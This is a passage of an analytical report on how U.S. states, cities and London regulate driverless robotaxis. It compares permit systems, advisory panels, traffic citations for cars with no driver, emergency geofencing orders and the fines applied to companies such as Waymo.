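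Two agencies with separate specialties can each do their job well and still miss something. In this case, important new evidence about road safety arrived after the DMV had made its decision, and it fell outside the other agency's remit. The DMV could still have restricted Waymo's permit, but the transit agency could not make the DMV reconsider the expansion before service began.

### Texas

Texas at first let companies start operating without special permission. Its 2017 law, Texas Transportation Code's *Section 545.452. Subchapter and Department Govern Exclusively* (2019), barred cities and state agencies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles.

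The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, lifted the ban on regulation by state agencies but kept it for cities. Since May 28, 2026, a company has needed authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Operating without authorization is a crime, and each day counts as a separate offense.

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the new requirements to robotaxis that had blocked first responders. Such incidents may explain some of the support for the requirements, but the law predates the Austin shooting. The sponsor's statement of purpose in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) concerns safety equipment for trucking companies that use independent contractors, and does not mention robotaxis.

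To obtain authorization in Texas, a company must acknowledge in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data, and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. It must also state that the vehicles comply with federal law and are registered and insured, and certify that it has given the state police a plan for first responders. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* does not list test mileage or a safety case among the requirements. The authorization is free and does not expire.

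In Texas, the regulator must approve a company's application if the paperwork is complete. Before the first driverless ride, the regulator therefore knows who the company is, which vehicles it will use and what it has promised. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists first responder plans from 16 companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, but a plan on file is weak evidence that a car will behave well at a fire.

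Tesla's robotaxi company appeared on Texas's list of authorized operators on the day enforcement began, according to the trade site EVMagz. In September it started offering Cybercab rides in Austin. A day later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car complied with federal rules, as reported in ABC13 Houston's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). Texas had required a statement of federal compliance, but had no duty to examine the reasons behind it. California also accepts a certification of compliance, although its DMV could refuse a permit if it doubted the car's safety. Senate Bill 2807 also exempted robotaxis, including the two-door Cybercab, from the Texas rule that ride-hailing cars must have four doors.

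Texas can attach conditions to a company's authorization only after TxDMV finds that a car is unsafe and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, "serious bodily injury", which roughly means an injury that threatens life or does lasting damage. TxDMV must then give the company notice and a reasonable time to fix the problem. The company can end the matter by certifying that it has fixed the problem and explaining how. If it doesn't, TxDMV can restrict or withdraw the authorization, and the company can appeal.

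The department can immediately suspend a company for failing to update its paperwork, but not for operating cars that endanger people.

Illegal school-bus passes might meet the injury threshold, because a child could step out in front of the car. A blocked ambulance is a harder case, because the danger depends on the patient's condition and on whether the crew can find another route. TxDMV says it is unlikely to act on complaints below the threshold, so it will probably not act on most complaints about stalled cars.

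The new system is still an improvement. The public and police can check whether a company has authorization, and TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) describes a new process for safety complaints. The table compares the Texas system with California's.

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before driverless commercial service | 100,000 test miles, a described safety case, and records of crashes and stalls | Written statements and a plan for first responders |
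| Can the agency refuse a complete application? | Yes, if it is not satisfied about the risk | No |
| Limits from the first day | Approved areas, road types, speeds and hours | None set by the authorization |
| Can it restrict a dangerous fleet at once? | Yes, for an "imminent hazard" | No, it must first allow time for a fix |
| Role of cities | Receive written notice | Barred from regulating |

A permit system matters most for companies with a short or poor record, and Texas must admit them on the same terms as Waymo. The best argument for the Texas approach is that getting a permit does not make a car drive well. Waymo has a good crash record in several states with lighter rules than California's, while Cruise obtained California permits and then did badly. But Cruise qualified under the old rules, which required neither minimum mileage nor a safety case.

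California's decisions can affect Texans too. In November 2026, Waymo temporarily suspended driverless freeway rides in every market after California regulators intervened (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

### New York and Minneapolis

In August 2025, New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars with a trained specialist behind the wheel, as state law required. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside the city, but she withdrew the plan the following month because it lacked support in the legislature.

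This gives officials about as much information as the first phase of testing in California. They can attach strict conditions, such as the cap of eight cars, but they can't learn how a car performs when nobody is there to correct it. If Waymo's cars would injure people much less often than New York's drivers do, delaying them also means accepting injuries that they might have prevented. This argument against delay is weaker for a developer with no comparable record, which is a reason to judge companies separately instead of admitting or excluding them all.

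A proposal in Minneapolis would allow driverless taxis but require a paid human monitor in each one. Like the Teamsters' campaign for operators in larger vehicles, it would protect jobs and put someone on hand when a car stalls, but leave companies little reason to offer the service.

California's DMV can also order a company to put a person in the car, but only until the company has fixed the problem. That seems a better use of the idea than the Minneapolis requirement, which would apply regardless of a company's record. Justifying that requirement as a safety measure would take evidence that a human monitor would prevent enough harm to outweigh the loss of most of the service.

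### Statewide rules or a local say

An ordinance like Minneapolis's would be illegal in Texas. California's cities have a slightly larger role, because a company must tell them in writing where and when its cars will operate. But they have no right to object to the DMV's decision, and the Public Utilities Commission has declined to give them a veto over passenger service.

The practical case for statewide rules is strong. A short trip around Los Angeles can pass through several cities, and a car that had to change its behavior at each boundary would be harder to test and probably less safe. Few cities employ anyone who could evaluate a safety case. A local veto could also protect existing businesses from competition. San Diego's transit agency, which regulates the city's taxis, argued in its protest that Waymo would harm the taxi industry and disrupt trolleys. The 29 responses in favor of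 Waymo's application included several from organizations for blind people, whose members might lose a useful service if a city refused to allow it.

Cities reply that they have to deal with the consequences. They run the fire engines and many of the buses, and they know which streets a parade will close. San Diego's agency argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether the service comes to their communities. Commission staff rejected the protest without deciding whether the agency was right, because they said the question was one of general policy and belonged in a separate rulemaking.

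Waymo had told the commission that local vetoes would create a "patchwork" of rules, which was also Duffy's objection to state laws. The argument is more convincing against city vetoes than against state laws, because a city boundary may run down the middle of a street and because a state with a working permit system can take over the cities' role. California has such a system, but Texas took power from its cities in 2017 and had no authorization system to enforce until 2026. Even its current system could not have immediately stopped Waymo's cars from driving near school buses, which is what the Austin school district wanted.

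Cities could influence permits without having a veto. Before approving a new area, the DMV could invite the local fire department and transit agency to propose specific limits, such as keeping driverless cars off a street with trolley tracks during a power cut, and give written reasons for rejecting any of them. The company would still deal with one regulator and one permit. Under this process, San Diego's concern about its trolleys would have gone to the DMV, which has the power to act on it.

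## How expert and legislative panels shape the rules

Virginia has no law specifically about driverless cars, so nothing expressly forbids them. Its legislators set up a panel in 2025 to work out what such a law should contain. Other governments have also used panels, with very mixed results.

### How a panel works

A legislature, a governor or an agency usually creates a panel through a law or an order, which sets the panel's question and deadline and specifies who appoints the members. The members may be legislators, officials, outside experts or representatives of companies and unions. They hear from researchers and interested parties over several meetings. Staff then draft options, the members vote, and the panel publishes a report.

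An advisory panel can recommend rules but cannot enact them, and whoever receives its report can usually ignore it. The panel's staff often have more influence than the formal structure suggests, because most members have other jobs and choose among options that the staff have written.

In a legislative inquiry, elected members choose their own subject and question witnesses, often to criticize the government. A forum has speakers and an audience but no members, so it cannot reach a collective view.

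### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get collective advice. Each committee needs a charter, and its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The agency must also prevent special interests and the officials who appointed the committee's members from inappropriately influencing its advice.

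The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires open meetings. The agency announces each meeting in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead, lets the public attend and submit statements, and makes the minutes and papers available. It can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets, which for a committee on driverless cars could include much of the most useful evidence.

The balance rule is hard to enforce. In 1989, a federal appeals court rejected a complaint that a food-safety committee lacked consumer representatives. One judge found the committee balanced enough, another thought courts had no workable standard for deciding, and the third disagreed with both.

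The Act does not require an agency to follow a committee's advice or to keep the committee active. In January 2017, the U.S. Department of Transportation set up a 25-member committee on automation in transport. The chief executive of General Motors and the mayor of Los Angeles co-chaired it, and the head of Waymo was a member. The committee met that month, days before President Trump first took office, and seems never to have met again.

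NHTSA's National AV Safety Forum of March 2026 was a meeting, not an advisory panel. Morrison announced changes to vehicle standards there. HSToday's *DOT Warns Autonomous Vehicles Must Safely Interact With First Responders* reports that the agency is drafting its new safety guidance "in collaboration with industry and safety experts".

The Act generally doesn't cover meetings at which an agency collects individual views, so NHTSA can consult ten companies one at a time without balancing them with critics or publishing minutes. First responders from Austin and San Francisco, who deal with the cars' failures, said at a 2026 NHTSA webinar that the cars tend to stop whenever they encounter something unfamiliar. But the agency largely decides whether to hear from such people.

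### Virginia's work group

Virginia's panel came out of a bill that Delegate Jackie Hope Glass introduced in 2025. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association opposed the original version and urged legislators to study the subject first. The General Assembly then passed a version that ordered a study.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 498* (2025) required the state's Secretary of Transportation to convene a work group and develop draft legislation. The group had to consider federal developments, other states' laws, and recommendations from the national associations of motor vehicle and highway officials. The report was due by November 1, 2026.

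The chairs of the two transportation committees chose five delegates and three senators for Virginia's work group on autonomous driving. The state police, the transportation department and the Department of Motor Vehicles each had a seat. The official membership list, the Virginia General Assembly's *Autonomous Driving Work Group*, has no seats for citizen members.

The Secretary could have added other stakeholders, but staff explained in the Autonomous Driving Work Group's *April 24, 2026 Meeting Agenda* (2026) that "inclusion and practical considerations" weighed against naming any. Robotaxi companies, unions, truckers, airports, counties and trial lawyers could therefore attend and speak but not vote.

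Opening the group to anyone was reasonable, because naming a few groups would have excluded the rest, and it kept companies from voting on their own rules. But open participation mostly helps organizations that can pay someone to attend a series of weekday-afternoon meetings. In July, Bradley Calhoun, who runs a service for disabled adults, was the only person to speak in the public comment period. News From The States reports that he asked the group to include disabled people and those who support them in its discussions of permits and data.

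The Autonomous Driving Work Group held five meetings in 2026, lasting about eight hours in total if the final one kept to its two-hour schedule. That is not much time to design a permit system, so the group depended heavily on its staff and researchers. Only three of the eight legislators attended in May, according to the group's *May 22, 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). Attendance improved in July after the group allowed members to take part remotely.

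### The evidence Virginia heard

Researchers from public institutions supplied most of the technical evidence. Tammy Trimble of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute compared other states' laws. Noah Goodall of the Virginia transportation department's research arm reviewed studies of how safely the cars drive, emphasizing independent ones.

In April, Goodall told the group that the federal crash reports lack mileage data and that an overall crash rate can hide problems. In earlier research, he had found that automated cars in California were struck from behind at 4.8 times the national rate. Another review had found that police could not switch off an automated driving system (ADS) without getting into the locked car.

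Industry representatives challenged several of the staff's ideas in July. They said that comparing the cars with an "unimpaired" human driver was entirely subjective, according to the Autonomous Driving Work Group's *July 24, 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). They also suggested that California's minimum test mileages were arbitrary. Laura Schewel, the deputy transportation secretary who ran the meetings, replied that Virginia wanted the smallest statistically meaningful threshold.

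At a meeting of the Autonomous Driving Work Group, Goodall cited a study that put cameras in people's cars and found that sober, cautious and attentive drivers crashed about 33% less per mile than average (*August 20, 2026 Virtual Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The benchmark is therefore not entirely subjective, although somebody had to judge from video whether a driver looked drunk or aggressive.

It also would not hurt Waymo much. Waymo has about 0.18 times as many injury crashes as average drivers. If careful drivers have 0.67 times as many, the comparison becomes:

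0.18 / 0.67 = 0.27

Waymo would still have about 73% fewer injury crashes than careful drivers. This estimate is rough because the 33% figure covers crashes in general, but it suggests that the industry was resisting a test its largest operator could pass easily, though a company with a weaker record would have more to lose from it.

For mileage, Goodall started from a national rate of 95 injury or fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or 0.95 per million. Suppose a system is exactly as dangerous as the average driver. Its chance of covering *m* million miles without such a crash is exp(−0.95*m*), which falls to 5% when:

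*m* = ln(20) / 0.95 = 3.15

A company would need to drive about 3.15 million miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars have a lower rate of such crashes than average. Crashes are more common in cities, and the higher benchmark crash rate Waymo uses for its service areas would cut the distance to roughly 800,000 miles. Both figures are far above California's 50,000 driverless miles.

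The industry's objection to California's threshold therefore had some merit, but a better-justified threshold would be much higher. Few new companies could afford to drive that far before earning any money. A phased pilot is a sensible solution, since a company can start small and expand as its record grows.

At the July meeting, someone raised the possibility that companies could manipulate their data. Industry representatives answered that NHTSA can audit the data and "is not shy" about using its powers. They also expressed concern about Virginia demanding more than NHTSA does. These answers are hard to reconcile, because the federal data include no mileage or independent verification, and a state that relied on them could not check a company's crash rate.

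### Virginia's vote and final report

The group voted on August 28, 2026, to recommend a phased pilot program run by Virginia's DMV. It would cover commercial services including robotaxis, deliveries, buses and heavy trucks, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026).

Workers' groups got less from the vote than they wanted. A second law, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the work group* (2026), had ordered a study of job losses and gains. Consultants began the study in the spring, and the Autonomous Driving Work Group's *August 28, 2026 Meeting Agenda* (2026) scheduled half an hour for them to present it on the day of the vote. Glass wanted a dedicated fund for displaced workers. Another member, Delegate Briana Sewell, said the vote did not address "the workers component".

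Local governments had no vote either. Waymo told the group in May that it was mapping Arlington and Alexandria, two of the places where driverless services are most likely to start in Virginia. All Virginia News notes that Arlington had no representative on the panel, though county staff watched the meetings. The state's association of counties asked the group in July for a local plan for dealing with police and a contribution to road maintenance. The regional airports authority wanted airports to keep the power to set their own rules.

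The final report was due on November 1, and Arlington's staff were still awaiting its public release that month. The General Assembly convenes on January 13, 2027, and doesn't have to accept any of the recommendations. The Autonomous Driving Work Group heard in April that legislators had carried over to 2027 two bills proposing a general framework.

New Virginia laws normally take effect in July, so a permit system is unlikely to start until more than two years after the legislature ordered the study. Companies can prepare to launch in the meantime. *Arlington leaders want a say in the future of Waymo in Virginia* (McCaffrey, 2026) included a photograph of a Waymo in Arlington on November 3.

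### The London Assembly inquiry

The London Assembly is an elected body that scrutinizes the city's mayor but cannot pass laws. Its Transport Committee published a report on its inquiry into driverless taxis in October 2026, when companies hoped to start London's first services before the end of the year.

The British government decides who may test driverless cars in London and who may carry passengers in them. But under the Automated Vehicles Act's permit system, it can't issue a passenger permit for London without the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers what TfL should take into account, including congestion, wheelchair access, passenger safety and emergency crews. It also calls for the licensing power to move to TfL.

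The committee's witnesses included Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency when robotaxis arrived there. He questioned the companies' safety claims. The members were also unconvinced that results from American cities would carry over to London's more complicated streets.

They had good reason for doubt beyond the street layout, because British drivers are harder to outperform on safety. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads over some 330 billion miles of driving, or roughly 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with about 1.2 in the United States. A car that is much safer than the average American driver might have a smaller advantage over the average British driver. However, Tumlin's experience covers the early years of the San Francisco service, which included Cruise, and Waymo has driven most of its miles since then.

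The committee also heard from private hire drivers who feared for their livelihoods, and it wants TfL to seek funding for a fair transition. The drivers' concern is legitimate but separate from whether the cars are safe. London politicians also have an obvious interest in concluding that London should have more power.

The committee's report could still influence TfL, which has promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent but has given no date. TfL can ignore the advice, or it can act on it by refusing consent until a company shows, for instance, how it will protect a passenger who is being assaulted. San Diego's transit agency had no veto when it protested against Waymo's expansion.

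### North Carolina and Colorado

North Carolina law has provided for an advisory panel on driverless cars since 2017. In August 2025, its members were still introducing themselves and agreeing on their purpose so that they could write a charter, according to the NC Fully Autonomous Vehicle Committee's *NC FAV Committee Meeting Summary* (2025). The panel now plans to meet quarterly. A standing panel can build knowledge that a temporary one loses, but only if it meets regularly and has work to do.

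Colorado's Autonomous Mobility Task Force is closer to a small regulator than to an advisory panel. Companies apply to it directly, and Trimble's survey lists it as the body responsible for oversight. It brings together the state's transportation department, police and vehicle-licensing division.

### Arizona and the 2018 Uber crash

Arizona's advisory committee on self-driving cars is the clearest cautionary example of a panel that existed mainly on paper. Governor Doug Ducey created it in August 2015 to advise state agencies, and its task was mostly to support testing. It reportedly met only twice before March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe.

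The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The test driver, who was supposed to catch such mistakes, was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the driver's distraction and Uber's poor safety management, and found that Arizona's insufficient oversight contributed to the crash.

In November 2019, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and explain how they would deal with inattentive test drivers. It also recommended that a group of independent experts evaluate each application before the state granted a permit. The NTSB asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

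Such a review might well have helped in Uber's case. The company had cut the staff in each test car from two to one a few months before the crash. An expert could have asked how Uber would keep a lone driver alert, and seen the weakness in its answer without access to its software.

Arizona did not adopt the idea, and a 2021 state law still relies on written statements from companies. Virginia's work group had to consider the motor vehicle association's recommendations, which indirectly brought the NTSB's proposal into its discussions. But the pilot program the group recommended leaves supervision to the DMV.

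### Outside review in California

California has come closer to what the NTSB wanted. According to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's review of a company's safety case "may involve consultation with third-party experts" when the company applies for a deployment permit or for a change such as a new area.

Because the rule uses the word "may", the department can approve every application without consulting anyone. The rule also doesn't require the experts to be independent of the company, or require the department to publish their advice or give reasons for rejecting it.

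Still, these experts could get evidence that most panels can't. The department can demand more information from an applicant, so a reviewer could ask for the test results behind a particular claim. Virginia's legislators could ask companies for evidence, but a company lost nothing directly by refusing.

Suitable reviewers may be hard to find because the people who understand these systems best often work for the companies, used to, or hope to. Even the insurers' study of Waymo's crashes had two authors with past industry ties. Banning everyone with industry experience would exclude too much knowledge. The department could instead publish reviewers' names and financial interests, exclude anyone with a recent tie to the applicant or a direct competitor, and release a summary of the advice without trade secrets.

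### How the panels compare

| | Independence | Access to company data | Speed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's work group | No company had a vote | Published or volunteered data | Over a year from the law to the report's deadline | Legislature meets in January 2027 |
| London Assembly committee | Elected members only | Published studies and witnesses | Reported shortly before planned launches | TfL has not issued its guidance |
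| Federal automation committee, 2017 | Executives sat with officials | Members' own knowledge | Apparently met once | None |
| Arizona's committee | The governor chose the members | No sign that it examined any | Reportedly two meetings before the crash | None |
| Outside experts in California | No rule requires it | Potentially the best | Part of each permit review | The department can ignore them |

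The most formally independent panels have had the least access to evidence. Companies don't have to show test results to elected members, who can publish what they like. A regulator can demand the results but may examine them in private with experts it chooses.

### Industry capture and technical knowledge

Critics of panels often worry about industry capture, in which officials or advisers come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. This can happen without corruption. If companies supply most of the data and attend every meeting, officials and advisers can come to share their view of what is practical.

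Virginia offers some evidence for the charge. The industry asked for a study instead of the original bill, and got one. In July, its representatives objected to limits on weight classes, and trucking interests indicated they might now want heavy vehicles included. The August recommendation covered heavy trucks. The vote did not include the workers' fund that Glass wanted.

But the companies did not get everything. The group recommended a permit requirement, which Virginia currently lacks. It also decided on a phased pilot, even though the industry had questioned the mileage thresholds that such phases might use. Legislators may have included trucks only because one law for all commercial vehicles is simpler. The details of the draft legislation will better show how much the companies got, especially whether the DMV can suspend a company for obstructing emergency crews. Industry representatives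 wanted immediate suspensions tied to safety, and a narrow definition of safety could exclude a car that blocks a road without hitting anyone.

Panels also need the companies' technical knowledge. The companies pointed out, for example, that traffic rules can interact in ways that make it hard to certify a promise to obey all of them. Without technical advice, a panel could easily write a rule that no car could meet, or one that every car could meet without becoming safer.

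Virginia's best protection against capture was Goodall, a state-employed researcher who could check what the companies told the group. When companies called a benchmark subjective, he could point to a study that had measured it. But he still had to rely on data that Waymo chose to publish, and he noted that not every manufacturer provides as much. Giving such researchers the power to demand mileage and incident records would probably do more to prevent capture than adding another seat for a critic, who would have only the published figures.

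The work group ends when it delivers its report. In July it discussed a permanent successor, which could be a committee of state agencies or a full advisory body with outside members. Outside members would give cities, workers and disabled passengers the formal role they lacked in 2026. They would need regular meetings and a right to a written reply from the DMV, or the new body could lose direction as North Carolina's did.

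## Traffic tickets and emergency orders for a car with no driver

A permit covers a whole fleet, but a police officer usually deals with one car that has just done something wrong. Until July 2026, California's officers had no way to penalize a driverless car for how it drove. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in front of them but could not write a ticket because nobody was in the driver's seat, as Rodriguez reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

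In California, a ticket for a moving violation, such as running a red light, must go to a licensed person and counts against that person's license, according to the Los Angeles Times article *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A robotaxi company has a permit but no driver's license. Parking tickets never caused this problem because the car's owner pays them.

California law defines the "operator" of a car with an empty driver's seat as whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". But this definition applies only to the part of the Vehicle Code about autonomous vehicles, so it doesn't make the company "the driver" under ordinary traffic rules.

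### The notice of noncompliance

California responded with the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), which became law on September 27, 2024. It created the notice of AV noncompliance, which police have been able to issue since July 1, 2026. The notice goes to the "manufacturer", which includes a company that adds an automated driving system (ADS) to a finished car, according to AGORA's copy of the act, *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). Waymo therefore receives the notices for its taxis even though other companies build the cars.

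California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out how officers report traffic violations by driverless cars. The officer writes a notice recording the alleged violation, the time and place, and the license plate, and confirms that the automated driving system was driving. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. An officer who saw the violation but did not stop the car sends copies of the notice to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.

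The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

Under this procedure, officers do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice after a traffic stop, so the department may depend on the company to report its own car. The deadline also starts only when the company receives the notice, which may be a piece of paper in an empty vehicle. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that somebody filmed a Waymo driving around San Francisco in November 2026 with a parking ticket still on its windshield. Requiring officers to send the DMV a copy would solve the problem at little cost.

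### No fine, but a possible investigation

Neither the act nor the California DMV's rules set a fine for a notice, although the department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), said police could "cite AV companies for moving violations". The company can dispute a notice, which creates no legal presumption that the car is unsafe.

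The DMV reviews the incident and decides what the company has to fix. It can demand camera footage and sensor data, and require the company to identify every similar incident and the software version involved. The second power is probably more useful, because the DMV could learn from a notice about one U-turn that the whole fleet has been making the same mistake.

If the company can't correct the behavior, or if violations continue, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. No set number of notices triggers this.

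Critics complained that the act did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to report one, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. Under rules the DMV has since issued, it can suspend a company's permit for breaking any deployment rule, including the requirement to report notices, normally after 30 days' warning. The department still decides what consequences the notice itself carries.

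### Reaching the company in an emergency

The act also gave emergency officials several ways to contact a company and get its cars moved.

| What the official does | What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the company's emergency line | Answer, using staff who know the car's situation | 30 seconds |
| Uses the voice device on the car | Connect the official to remote staff | 30 seconds |
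| Sends an emergency geofencing directive | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area | 2 minutes |
| Asks to begin sending these directives | Provide the information needed to do so | 30 business days |
| Tries to move the car by hand | Allow access, if the car has an override | None |

The 30-second rule for answering calls should prevent a repeat of the 53-minute wait during the San Francisco blackout, but it doesn't ensure that the road is cleared. The remote staff must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, "or" make it move as the official directs. Read literally, the "or" lets a company comply with staff who can only immobilize the car, which wouldn't help an ambulance stuck behind it.

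The override rule applies only to cars that have an override system. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explained that it narrowed the requirement after companies questioned whether "purpose-built" vehicles could let an official take over. Moving a stalled Zoox may therefore depend entirely on remote staff or a tow truck.

The requirement for a voice device could also face a legal challenge. Covington's lawyers pointed out on Inside Global Tech that it regulates design, so it may encroach on NHTSA's authority over vehicles.

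### What must happen within two minutes

A police officer, firefighter or dispatcher can send a geofencing directive by any common means of communication. The directive must identify the area, for instance by an address or intersection, and give an initial duration. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the directive.

The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, and no rule sets a time by which the cars must have left.

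The DMV's original, stricter draft prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that issued the directive let them return. The department accepted comments that the draft went further than the act allowed, and in a revised text it replaced the prohibition with the duty to issue a direction (California DMV, 2026).

Its April announcement was much less careful. It said driverless cars were "not permitted to enter" the area and any already inside "must exit". A fire chief who read only the announcement could reasonably expect an empty street after two minutes, which the regulation doesn't guarantee.

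The DMV has good reason not to set a strict deadline for leaving, since a car surrounded by hoses and firefighters may be safer standing still than trying to drive out. But it could require companies to report when each car received the instruction and when it left. Otherwise, a company could meet the two-minute limit every time while its cars kept blocking ambulances.

More cars can also arrive within two minutes. At 25 mph, a car travels about 4,400 feet in that time, more than four times the 1,000-foot radius that Austin's emergency staff expect companies to avoid. The directive's effectiveness depends heavily on how early a dispatcher sends it, and dispatchers are busiest in the first minutes of a major emergency.

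The law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", so a city probably can't use a directive to keep cars away from a planned event. San Francisco's streets jammed around a fireworks display on July 4, 2026, three days after the rules took effect. Even if the jam itself counted as an emergency, the city might not have been able to send a directive yet, because companies have 30 business days to help an agency start sending them. For a request made on July 1, that period would have run until mid-August.

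### A fine for long blockages

A newer California law, Senate Bill 1246 by Senator Dave Cortese of San Jose, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

The law also requires companies to have local support staff from 2028. The 2024 act did not require them to send anyone to a stuck car, as Conklin (2026) noted in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill's July version described "local incident technicians", who could work for the company or a large contractor and whose services could include towing.

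The 30-minute threshold is very high. Waymo says its car that blocked an ambulance after the Austin shooting moved out of the way in less than three minutes. The fine might still persuade companies to station staff nearby, but it will not apply to most of the delays that worry ambulance crews.

The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill contradicted the 2024 act and the DMV's rules, and imposed arbitrary requirements instead of setting performance goals. The concern about conflict is fair, since companies had just begun adapting to the earlier rules, but it is less convincing for on-scene help, which those rules did not require.

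### States that can write a ticket

Texas avoided California's problem in 2017 by treating the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator when deciding whether the car obeyed traffic law. Police in the Austin school district ticketed Waymo for passing stopped school buses, and Waymo paid the tickets.

Austin has also fined Waymo for parking. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) reports 83 tickets, 64 of them for the same habit. Popa's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (2026) identifies that habit as stopping in tow-away zones and gives total fines of $9,325, or about $112 per ticket if the total covers all 83.

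Since 2018, an order from Arizona's governor has also allowed police to cite the company operating a driverless car. The power does little if officers don't know they have it or what to write on the form, and they don't always use it. In June 2024, police in Phoenix stopped a Waymo that had driven into the oncoming lane, then let it go. According to the dispatch record, they were unable to issue a citation to a computer.

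### How many notices California has issued

There appears to be no public count of the notices issued since July 2026, and the rules do not require the DMV to publish one. We therefore can't tell whether police are using the notices or whether any have led to software changes.

The DMV's most serious action since July was to bar Waymo from freeways on November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones and two recent incidents in the Bay Area. In one of the Bay Area incidents, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Maxwell dated the footage to November 10, the day before the restriction took effect.

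There is no public evidence that notices played any part. The DMV does not need to wait for a notice because it can act on reports from other agencies or the public. Notices are more likely to matter for ordinary violations that nobody films.

### Whether fines or records work better

Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He thinks what happens next matters more than whether the state imposes a fine or just keeps a record.

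Parking tickets are a rough test of the first claim. San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, according to city figures reported in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The fines totaled $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. The pace rose from 11 tickets a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026.

Waymo's business was growing quickly over the same period, so its cars may not have been parking illegally any more often per trip. But the fines were clearly too small to stop the practice. In 2026 they came to about $17,000 a week, or about five cents for each of the roughly 357,000 weekly rides Waymo was providing in California by September. If only a third of those rides were in San Francisco, the fines came to about 14 cents per ride in the city.

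This shows only that small fines are weak. A legislature could increase the amount each time a company repeats the same violation, so that fixing the software soon becomes cheaper than paying. Illegal parking is also unusually tempting because it can save a passenger a walk. A company gains much less from an illegal U-turn and has more to lose from the publicity.

Human drivers are deterred not only by fines but also by the risk of losing their licenses for repeated violations. The equivalent for a company is its permit, and this is the best argument for notices. The act's author, Assembly Member Phil Ting, argued that with enough data the DMV could track safety better and adjust permits when necessary, Land Line reported.

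Notices could work well as an early warning. Suppose a company normally receives five a month for illegal turns, but gets 12 in the month after a software update. If nothing had changed, 12 or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 180. The DMV would have good reason to ask for the company's records. It also receives mileage reports, so it can account for fleet growth.

However, the data will be poor if officers rarely fill in the form. A notice brings in no money and may not lead to any action, so an officer may decide it isn't worth the time. A low count could result from either good driving or little enforcement, and comparisons between cities would be unreliable. The DMV could encourage officers by publishing the number of notices for each company and type of violation, along with what the company did in response.

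California could attach a modest, rising fine to each notice and still use the record of notices to decide on permits. The fine would also give a company a reason to contest mistaken notices, which would make the record more accurate.

### Criminal responsibility

Serious driving offenses, such as reckless driving and vehicular manslaughter, generally require a person who drove and was at fault. A robotaxi has no test driver to charge, unlike the Uber car in the 2018 crash. Prosecutors charged that car's test driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company.

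Most of the other candidates are hard to hold responsible. A passenger who taps a button to start the ride has no control over the driving, and Britain has passed a law to protect a self-driving car's user from prosecution for how it drives. An engineer may have written a small part of the software years before the crash. A remote assistant may have had only a few seconds to respond to a query from the car. A remote driver who was steering is a much more plausible defendant, but robotaxi companies don't normally use remote drivers.

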